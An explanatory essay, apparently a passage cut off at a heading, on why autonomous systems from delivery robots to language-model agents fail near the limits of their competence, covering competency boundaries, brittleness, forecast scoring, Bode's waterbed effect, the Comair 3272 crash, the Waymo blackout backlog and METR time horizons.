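# Why autonomous systems fail near the limits of their competence, and how those limits can be detected

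## Competence, task demands and brittleness

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task someone has given it, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, planning software or an assistant built on a language model. Its designers assume, for example, that the roads match the map, the sensors work and the customer's request is of a kind they foresaw. While these assumptions hold, the system tends to perform about as well as its designers intended. Near the limits of these assumptions, a slightly longer route or slightly worse weather can make a dependable system fail most of the time, often without any sign in its output. People who rely on such a system have reason to ask why its performance can drop so steeply, and whether a person, a monitor or the system itself could have predicted the drop.

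*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines competence in terms of an agent, its context, the outcomes and an evaluator's standard, rather than as a property of the system alone. The agent is the set of algorithms, models and data that choose the actions, including any approximations the designers made to get an answer in reasonable time. It excludes hardware, so one agent can run on a fleet of trucks. The context includes the limits of the hardware, the starting position, the physical surroundings and every changing condition that affects the task but is missing from the agent's own model, such as the temperature of its processor. An outcome is any result that someone cares about, such as delivery time, damaged goods or courtesy to other road users. The evaluator is whoever judges the agent, which could be a dispatcher, a city official, another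 program or the agent itself. The evaluator compares the outcomes with a competency standard, which consists of one or more benchmarks, such as an expected rate of successful deliveries or an acceptable fraction of damaged goods.

Competence is the degree to which a particular agent meets that standard on a particular task in a particular context. Israelsen and colleagues borrow Herbert Simon's comparison of rational behaviour to scissors, in which one blade is the structure of the task environment and the other is the actor's computing power.

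The competency boundary is the set of conditions at which an agent stops meeting a given standard reliably. A useful statement of the boundary gives specific limits. The paper's example is a truck that can operate safely over 80 km, with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, with its sensors between 0 and 30°C. This statement does not establish whether the truck would operate safely or fail outside those limits.

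Some researchers measure the limit of an agent's competence on a single dimension. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of tasks it can complete from end to end with acceptable reliability, where complexity mostly means the number of steps. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate task demands and the abilities of language models on the same 18 scales. In their toy example, a system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) meets a task with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low, even though the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5. The prediction depends on the margin, the difference between what the agent can do and what the task demands, on the dimension where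 it is smallest.

### A truck, a gang and a deadline

Israelsen and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a truck that carries doughnuts across a road network to a destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the cargo if it meets the truck. The gang's exact position is unknown, but the agent can estimate it from sensors along the roads. The direct road is quicker but riskier than a detour that might let the sensors locate the gang. Before each run, a human supervisor who knows little about the software decides whether to proceed or cancel.

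The agent plans with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. The model has a set of states (here, where the truck and the gang are), a set of actions (go straight, turn left, turn right, go back, stay), a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ (at least 0 and less than 1) makes later rewards count for less. If the sensors cannot locate the gang exactly, the planner has to work with probabilities for its possible positions instead of one known state. The paper mostly uses the simpler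 case, in which the state is known.

In the example, the truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for arriving. Suppose the evaluator's standard is to break even, counting all points at full value. The truck must then arrive uncaught within ten steps. In 10,000 simulations of an optimal policy for a typical network, the truck got through slightly less often than the gang caught it. Better planning would not have helped, because the policy was already optimal for that model and the roads were too hard for the truck to meet the standard reliably.

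They then ran optimal policies on three different networks. On the first, capture was unavoidable. The second had few routes, so success depended on the gang happening to move the right way. The third had several escape routes, and the agent's prospects were much better. The agent's design was the same each time, so these differences came from the network. A poor policy can also cause failure on an easy network. On the third network, a policy whose calculation had not converged produced only negative totals in simulation. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a study of language-model agents, similarly distinguishes whether a task is feasible at all from whether a given agent can solve a feasible one. A supervisor sees the same failed delivery in both cases, but better software is called for only when the task was feasible and the agent failed at it.

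The boundary can move even when the truck and its roads don't change. Raising the standard from 0 points to 400 cuts the limit from ten steps to six, so a seven-step run that would have succeeded now fails. In this model, a stricter standard can therefore be equivalent to a tighter deadline. A compulsory stop far from the destination has a similar effect because it uses up steps.

Degraded sensors are a worse case because no one has told the agent that anything has changed. Suppose unusual weather makes the roadside readings less accurate, and the designers never allowed for that. The agent keeps planning around the wrong location for the gang and more runs end in capture, but its model still gives the old odds. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, simulated a related problem with a delivery robot on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged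 the robot, while patches of dust degraded its sensors and made its movements erratic. When the experimenters moved the obstacles ten steps into the run, a robot that had assessed its chances only at the start made significantly fewer deliveries than one that reassessed when it met something unexpected.

Some changes do not affect an agent's performance, and those that do may look small. As Israelsen and colleagues point out, an agent that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies. But it may struggle to save fuel or avoid potholes if its designers did not plan for those requirements. A broken assumption does not guarantee failure either, and the agent may still succeed if, for example, the gang's motorcycles break down.

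### Brittle and graceful systems

How much performance an agent loses beyond its boundary is a separate question from where the boundary lies. Brittleness is a rapid fall in performance when events push a system past what it can handle. The safety researcher David Woods built a general theory around this phenomenon. Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of performance as demands rise. Suppose two trucks are tested at four settings, with the sensors getting steadily worse. One succeeds on 95, 88, 80 and 71 per cent of its runs, and the other on 95, 94, 93 and 20 per cent. A tester who stopped at the third setting would choose the second truck without seeing its sharp drop at the fourth.

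*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of graceful degradation, taken from aviation and other safety-critical engineering, to language-model agents. It measures robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by accuracy without it. Most of the 15 models tested lost little accuracy when the researchers injected tool failures, but many lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. So an agent can be robust to one disturbance and brittle to another that looks milder. Testing at a single level of disturbance also gives little evidence about whether accuracy would drop sharply at a higher level.

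In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) described expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, as "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually failed to recognise their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before. Under the heading *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy explained that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic works, and that MYCIN had no means of predicting what happens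 to a patient under treatment. The program replied "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium that was not in its database, but this check could not catch cholera, which it recognised by name but was not competent to treat. McCarthy noted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well, and that MYCIN did reasonably well with such a user.

### What it means to predict a failure

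People use "predictable failure" for at least three different things, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

A prediction about a class of tasks identifies conditions under which failures will become common. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5 per cent. How winding the road is predicts nearly all the variation in one system's performance, and fog does the same for another. For two more, both factors are needed. The last two follow some complicated pattern, or none. A passenger can therefore know more about how some of these systems will perform before setting out than about others. Zhou and colleagues make the same criticism of real benchmarks. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, but that score can't be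 used to determine whether it will solve a particular problem, even a plainly easy one.

A prediction about a given task is narrower because it covers one road network, one starting point for the truck and a probable location for the gang. It can be a probability instead of a yes or no. For the typical network above, the correct prediction is that the truck gets through a little less than half the time.

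A prediction about a single attempt, such as tonight's run, is narrower still. The outcome depends on which way the gang actually turns, and before departure a forecaster who knows only the model cannot improve on the success rate for the task. Evidence that arrives during the run may make a better prediction possible.

Agents differ in how far their results can be predicted from the task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task, then average the scores over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time can score very differently. If one always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, its consistency is 1, and anyone who knows the task can predict the result. If the other succeeds on 60 per cent of its attempts at every task, its consistency is 0.04,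 and knowing the task doesn't improve a prediction based on the average success rate. With five runs per task, the researchers found low consistency in all 15 models, even with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the model allowed it. For language-model agents, much of the uncertainty about the result seems to remain even when the exact task is known.

### Scoring a forecast of success

A forecast of success can be wrong in two ways, so *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides predictability into calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80 per cent of the runs with a forecast of 80 per cent should succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures.

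The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting forecasts into bins by stated confidence, then averaging the gaps between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. A perfect score is 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher score, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it is a "proper" score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe.

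Suppose the truck makes five runs on an easy network and five on a hard one. It succeeds on four of the easy runs and two of the hard ones. Three forecasters estimate the probability of success beforehand.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.6 for every run | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Knows the network | 0.8 on the easy network, 0.4 on the hard one | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
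| Overconfident ranker | 0.95 for the six successes, 0.85 for the four failures | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The forecaster who knows the network ranks 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and ranks 2 in the wrong order. If each tie counts as half, the result is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

The forecaster who knows only the average is perfectly calibrated but can't help a supervisor choose which runs to cancel. The overconfident ranker has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a supervisor who cancelled every run it rated below 0.9 would never lose a doughnut, although someone would have to find that threshold first. Past records can be used to correct the ranker's calibration, since they show that the runs it rates at 0.85 fail, but no relabelling can rank runs that all have the same forecast. The calibration error also depends on the choice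 of bins. The table puts 0.95 and 0.85 in separate bins; a single bin from 0.8 to 1 would reduce the ranker's error from 0.37 to 0.31 without any change in the forecasts.

The forecaster in the middle row has full information about the tasks but none about the individual attempts. It gives every attempt on the same network the same forecast, so its AUROC within either network is exactly 0.5, and its overall 0.71 comes entirely from telling the easy network from the hard one. A respectable AUROC over a mixture of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can pick out the attempts that are about to fail. Testing that requires comparing attempts at the same task.

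All of these measures assess how accurate the forecast is, not how well the truck drives. If the gang catches a truck every night, and the forecast always gives capture as certain, the forecast has a perfect Brier score. Israelsen and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's perceived competency from its actual competency, and use the Brier score to check how well the two match.

In practice, calibration can also improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of tasks that involved web browsing and handling files, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

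## Why performance collapses at the limits of a design

Knowing why systems fail where they do makes failures easier to forecast, and much of the reason lies in how people design the systems. Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making with limited information and limited computing power. Israelsen and colleagues point out that this applies to both an autonomous system, which cannot consider everything before it acts, and its designers, who could not consider everything before they built it. The designers planned for only some of the factors that affect the task.

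Some omissions are deliberate. To guarantee the best policy for the doughnut truck, a planner would have to examine every combination of state and action, which takes too long on a large road network, so many planners examine only the states the truck can reach from its current one. Other omissions go unnoticed because they lie in the choice of variables or training data. The designers may have assumed that the truck fits down every road on the map, that it can clear an ordinary pothole and that its processor won't overheat. Israelsen and colleagues argue that when any such assumption fails, the chance of competent performance falls, "often drastically".

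This conclusion is deduced from how designers work, without measuring how far performance falls, but simple arithmetic shows why the fall could be large. Suppose a delivery depends on 20 assumptions that fail independently, and any one failure ruins it. If each assumption holds on 99 per cent of runs, all 20 hold on 82 per cent. If worse conditions reduce each one to 95 per cent, all 20 hold on only 36 per cent. Real systems survive some broken assumptions, so the fall is usually smaller.

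Assumptions can also fail together, which makes backups less useful. Suppose the truck has two ways of locating the gang, and each fails on one run in 100. If the failures are independent, both methods fail on one run in 10,000. If hot weather causes every failure and always disables both methods, they fail together on one run in 100. A designer who tested each method separately would measure the same failure rate in both cases.

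### Finite capacity and surprise

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility starts from the facts that every system has finite resources and that its surroundings keep changing. Every system can therefore handle only a limited range of events, called its envelope, and will eventually face an event outside it. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods describes the boundary of the envelope as a transition zone. This zone can be sharp or blurred, fixed or moving, and the people in charge may know it well or badly.

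An event can fall outside a system's envelope without being rare. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software-engineering magazine Increment, Woods distinguishes low-frequency events from "model surprise". A flood expected once in a century is a low-frequency event. Engineers may misjudge its frequency, but they can decide how high to build the wall. Model surprise is an event that the system's model of the world does not cover. If the truck's planner has no variable for weather, it cannot assign a probability to a storm, however long it calculates.

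Woods uses "capacity for maneuver" to mean whatever a system has left to respond with. A system is saturated when current demands have used all of it. The risk of saturation depends on how the remaining capacity compares with current and imminent demands. This gives one explanation for sudden collapse. A system with half its capacity in reserve can produce the same results today as a system with almost none, but a small extra demand leaves only the second one unable to respond.

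Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources or changing priorities. It differs from graceful degradation, in which performance declines slowly. In Woods's example, a hospital emergency department responds to an accident with many casualties by taking over more space, borrowing staff and changing how it works with the rest of the hospital. Woods argues that no unit can hold enough reserves by itself, so neighbouring units have to notice when it is close to saturation and help. They have to act on early signs, because the problem will have grown by the time the evidence is definitive.

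Woods lists three ways in which this ability breaks down. In "decompensation", disturbances grow faster than the system can respond, until it can no longer adapt. In "working at cross-purposes", groups pursue sensible local goals in ways that obstruct each other. In the third, the system gets stuck in outdated approaches. His example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, when managers under schedule pressure discounted evidence of danger. He also argues that most systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff quietly make up for the gaps. A knowledgeable physician would have done this for MYCIN, so the program's record would have overstated the quality of its design.

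### Robust yet fragile

In 2000 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle offered an explanation for why better engineering can't extend a system's envelope in every direction, which they called highly optimised tolerance. When designers optimise a system for the disturbances they expect, it becomes robust to those disturbances but fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in the design. Others have shortened this to "robust yet fragile".

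Their best-known example is a model forest on a square grid. More trees mean more timber, but a spark burns every tree connected to the one it lands on. If the owner plants at random, fires can cross the whole forest once trees fill about 59 per cent of the grid. An owner who knows where sparks usually land can put most of the firebreaks there and plant far more densely, which raises the average yield. But this leaves very large blocks of trees in the areas where sparks are rare. If sparks begin to land there, or a firebreak has a gap, one fire can destroy much of the forest.

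To calculate the trade in a smaller case, suppose the doughnut company has 40 sensors to divide between a north road and a south road. When the gang attacks on one road, the average loss in boxes is 400 divided by the number of sensors there. The designers expect nine in ten attacks to be on the north road.

| Sensors (north/south) | Loss per attack, north | Loss per attack, south | Average if 90% of attacks are in the north | Average if 90% are in the south |
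|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30/10 | 13.3 | 40 | 16 | 37.3 |

The 30/10 split is the best one for the expected attacks and saves four boxes per attack compared with an even split. If the gang moves south, the 30/10 split loses 17 more boxes. A third road that nobody had thought about would have no sensors.

The company doesn't have to accept this fragility. It could keep the even split and give up the four boxes in exchange for protection against a change in the gang's habits, or buy more sensors and reduce its losses on both roads. Carlson and Doyle's argument is strongest where resources are fixed and designers are under pressure to get the best average result. Some systems are brittle for other reasons. MYCIN failed on cholera because of a gap in its knowledge, whether or not anyone had optimised the rest of the program.

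### What feedback control has to pay back

Control engineering has an exact version of this trade-off. A feedback controller compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing, then corrects the difference. Its sensitivity, S, is the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller divided by the size of the effect without it. If S is 0.1 for a truck that steers itself in a crosswind, the wind pushes the truck off course a tenth as far as it would without the controller. If S is above 1, the controller makes the effect larger. This can happen because corrections take time. When the wind changes direction quickly, the steering may still be correcting for the last gust when the next one arrives from the other side, so the steering and the new gust push the truck the same way.

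Sensitivity therefore depends on ω, the frequency of the disturbance, in radians per second (one full cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, showed in the 1940s that

∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

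For the equation to hold, the system and controller must be linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and their behaviour must not change over time. They must be stable both with the feedback connected and with it cut. The response around the loop must also fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω², as it does in most physical equipment.

Suppose a designer cuts the sensitivity S to 0.1 for all disturbances between 0 and 1 rad/s. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.30, so ln S has an area of −2.30 over that band, and amplification at higher frequencies must offset it with an area of 2.30. If the controller can spread the amplification evenly from 1 to 10 rad/s, a band nine units wide, ln S must be 2.30/9 = 0.256 there, and S is 1.29. An uneven spread would give a higher peak, so 1.29 is the lowest peak the designer can achieve within that band. If slow motors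 or delayed sensors confine the amplification to between 1 and 2 rad/s, ln S must average 2.30 over a band one unit wide, and S must reach at least 10. Gusts at the peak frequency would then push the truck at least ten times as far as they would with no controller.

The required area of amplification is larger for a system that is unstable without control, such as a rocket balancing on its exhaust. If its errors would grow in proportion to eᵗ, with t in seconds, the right-hand side of Bode's equation becomes π instead of 0, and the required area rises from 2.30 to 5.44. The minimum peak becomes 1.83 over the wide band and about 230 over the narrow one, which no real machine could tolerate.

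The peak also determines how much error in the designer's model the controller can tolerate. A feedback loop is on the verge of instability when a signal that travels once around it returns with exactly the strength and timing needed to sustain itself. This corresponds to a loop response of −1, and the shortest distance between the actual response and −1 equals 1 divided by the peak sensitivity. In the truck example, that distance is 0.77 for the wide band but only 0.1 for the narrow one. With the narrow band, a heavier load or a worn motor could start swerves that grow by themselves. Someone who tested the truck only in slowly changing wind would rate the two designs as equally good.

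### How automatic compensation hides the boundary

Because feedback cancels disturbances, a system under automatic control can look steady while its controller makes larger and larger corrections. This can end in an accident, as it did for Comair Flight 3272 on 9 January 1997. The Embraer EMB-120 turboprop was approaching Detroit on autopilot when it rolled out of control and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

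Several margins were shrinking at the same time. A thin, rough layer of ice had built up on the aircraft, the flaps were retracted, and air traffic control had told the crew to slow to 150 knots. The crew then received an instruction to turn left. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, attributes the loss of control to the combination of ice and low airspeed with the flaps retracted.

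About five seconds into the turn, the aircraft had banked 23 degrees to the left at 156 knots, and the control wheel began to move back to the right. Seven seconds later the wheel was moving farther right, but the aircraft was still rolling left. After another seven seconds, with the bank beyond 45 degrees and the speed down to 146 knots, the autopilot disconnected. In less than two seconds the wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, the bank went from 45 to 140 degrees, and the nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to 17 degrees below it. The recording ended about 14 seconds after that.

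For roughly 14 seconds, the autopilot had been moving the wheel against a roll it could not stop. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the need for more and more right wheel. With the autopilot engaged, the crew could see this only by watching the wheel or the bank, and when it disengaged they were left with an aircraft already beyond its normal limits and almost no time to respond. This was what Woods calls decompensation, in which a controller uses up its capacity while a disturbance grows.

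The NTSB placed the main blame on the Federal Aviation Administration rather than the autopilot. It faulted the agency for inadequate icing certification standards, for not ensuring that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure, and for not requiring adequate minimum airspeeds. It listed the crew's decision to fly near the lower end of the speed range among the contributing factors. Some of the trouble was visible before the autopilot disconnected, since the captain remarked on the low-speed indicator about three seconds earlier. But the report included the operation of autopilots in icing among its safety issues, and the recorded wheel movements show that the autopilot's control effort was an earlier sign of trouble than its disconnection.

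### A queue of waiting cars

A resource that many machines share can also become saturated. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a response, which added to the traffic jams.

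Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were dark by noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the count overstates the number of cars that were waiting for an answer at a dark signal. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that people had to move more than 60 cars manually.

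Waymo disclosed at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, CBS News reported in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That is at least 35 cars per worker, which can be ample staffing if few cars need help at once.

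A standard queueing model shows how abruptly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose requests arrive at random and each takes one of the 70 workers a minute on average (a figure invented for this example), so together they can handle 70 requests a minute. With 63 requests a minute, the average wait for a worker is about 2.5 seconds. With 69.3 a minute, it is about 77 seconds. With 77 a minute, the queue grows by seven requests a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait about six minutes. A 22 per cent increase in demand has turned a barely noticeable delay into one that gets longer until demand falls. The waiting times at 63 requests a minute gave little sign that the system was already using 90 per cent of its capacity.

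The model assumes that requests are independent, but in a power cut they are not, because hundreds of cars meet the same problem at the same time. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting for an answer is cautious for a single car, but when a large fleet does it during a blackout, traffic can come to a standstill.

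Delays can then cause further delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could produce "spiraling delays" worse than the staff shortage alone would cause. CBS News gave another explanation, that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, but neither of Waymo's accounts mentions this. Lost connections may have affected some cars, but they do not explain a surge of requests that reached the remote workers.

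Waymo's remedies mostly reduce demand for remote help. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should also make sure operators have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The computer engineer Philip Koopman argued in the same article that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and damage networks as well as cut the power, so telling the cars about a blackout would solve only part of the problem.

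### Where the explanation runs out

Bode's integral theorem holds only for systems that meet its conditions. A queue of robotaxis, a medical program and a language model do not, so the waterbed is at most an analogy for them. The theorem can also stop applying to aircraft and trucks when a motor or control surface reaches its physical limit, because a larger command then no longer produces a larger response and the system is no longer linear. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that amplification exists at some frequencies. Whether a disturbance occurs at those frequencies depends on the surroundings.

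Woods's theory covers far more systems but is much harder to test. All three of his breakdowns seem to fit the San Francisco outage: the backlog was decompensation, the cars that blocked each other were working at cross-purposes, and the confirmation checks were an outdated approach. But such matches are easy to make after the event. Predicting a collapse would require measuring a system's remaining capacity and comparing it with the demands to come. A call centre can count its free workers, but there is no agreed unit for the capacity of a hospital or a company to deal with surprises. Woods also defines brittleness as having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, so without independent measurements, the main evidence that a system was brittle is that it collapsed.

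Researchers met this difficulty when they applied Woods's theory to the Fyra V250, a high-speed train for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered commercial service on 9 December 2012 after years of delay. The operators withdrew all the trains 39 days later, after one lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down. The researchers coded reports, memos and videos about the project, compared them with 24 patterns taken from the theory's ten statements, and found 21 of the patterns. The three they could not fully find included capacity for maneuver, the quantity at the centre of the theory. Nobody on the project had tracked it, and the researchers said there is still no way to measure it.

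The study shows that people can use the theory to describe a failed project in detail, but not that the theory predicts failure. The researchers chose the project because it had failed and did not compare it with a successful one, so a train that worked might have shown the same patterns. They also tested no rival theory, and one person did all the coding.

None of these theories implies that every system must collapse at its boundary. An even split of sensors, a wide band for the amplification and spare workers in the call centre all make the decline gentler, though they have drawbacks in normal conditions. The machine's behaviour once it runs out of options also matters. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback, and he doubts that pausing in an active traffic lane should be classified the same way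 as reaching a safe stop. A robotaxi that pulled over whenever the call centre took too long to answer would still delay its passenger, but it would let the fire engine behind it through.

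## How success falls as tasks get harder

Woods's theory can't give an engineer the rate at which a system's performance falls as its tasks get harder. Researchers can measure that rate for a language model, because they can run it on hundreds of tasks and count its successes. They often summarise the counts with a logistic curve, in which the probability of success is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

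Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the margin is ability minus difficulty. The boundary is the point where the margin is zero and the probability of success, p, is 50 per cent. The slope, a, determines how quickly p falls near the boundary as tasks get harder.

The curve comes from item response theory, a family of statistical methods for scoring exams. These methods estimate the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the answers alone. A question counts as difficult if even able candidates tend to miss it, and a candidate counts as able if they answer difficult questions correctly.

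Suppose that one unit of difficulty is a doubling of the task's length. The table gives the chance of success for three slopes.

| Slope a | One doubling above the boundary | At the boundary | One doubling below | Two below | Three below | Growth in length that takes success from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | about 120 times |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 6.8 times |
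| 4 | 2% | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.6 times |

A slope of 4 describes a brittle system, but its users can easily protect themselves, since it succeeds 98 per cent of the time on tasks half as long as the boundary. A slope of 0.4 describes graceful degradation, but a user would have to cut the task to about 1/160 of the boundary length to reach 95 per cent success.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

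METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven were machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where METR had no timed attempts to use.

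Each language model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or failure. In METR's version of the logistic curve, difficulty is the logarithm of the human time and ability is the logarithm of h, the model's 50% time horizon. METR fits h and a slope to each model's results, whereas the usual exam version gives each question its own slope. Because human times fix the difficulties in advance, testing another model doesn't change the first one's horizon, though in ordinary item response theory it could change every score.

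The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by 1.39/a doublings, where a is the slope and 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds of success at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.7 and 0.54. At these slopes, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the tasks a model can do dependably are much shorter than its headline 50% horizon.

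The 50% and 80% horizons can diverge widely, as two models from 2025 show. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relayed METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original suite gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, rounds to 4 hours 50. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. The implied slope fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and on the fitted curve for Opus 4.5, success falls from 80% to 20% as task length rises from 27 minutes to about 52 hours. That slope is a rough estimate, because few of METR's tasks were that long.

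These curves are of little use to someone who needs 95 per cent reliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to that level gives a horizon of under two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues caution that they could not confidently measure success rates that high. Doing so would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed almost in a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,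 although both are tenfold increases. Their horizons also predicted held-out results better than those from the original method.

### Steep boundaries under a gentle curve

A model's average success can fall gradually as tasks get harder even if its success on each kind of task falls sharply, so a gentle average curve does not prove that the model degrades gently on any particular kind. Suppose a model has a steep slope of 4 on every kind of task, but human time understates the difficulty of half the tasks by two doublings and overstates the difficulty of the other half by two. At the boundary, the model solves almost none of the understated tasks and nearly all of the overstated ones, so its average is 50 per cent. The average is 51 per cent at one doubling below the boundary, 75 per cent at two and 99 per cent at three.

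METR's data contain much of this mixing. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either solved a task on every run or failed it on every run in 83 per cent of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 per cent of cases. Zhao also describes an analysis by Moss that let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In that analysis, the 80 per cent horizon for a typical task differed by a factor of about ten from the horizon for a mixture of tasks.

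A 50 per cent success rate therefore often combines tasks the model nearly always solves with tasks it almost never solves. One trial run would then predict success on a task better than the task's length does. Some of the agreement between runs may be artificial, since Zhao notes that runs launched together on shared infrastructure can succeed or fail together. The agreement also contrasts with the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured. However, they used different tasks, and METR's suite includes many tasks that are far too easy or too hard for a given model, on which runs agree anyway.

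### Messy tasks and long tasks

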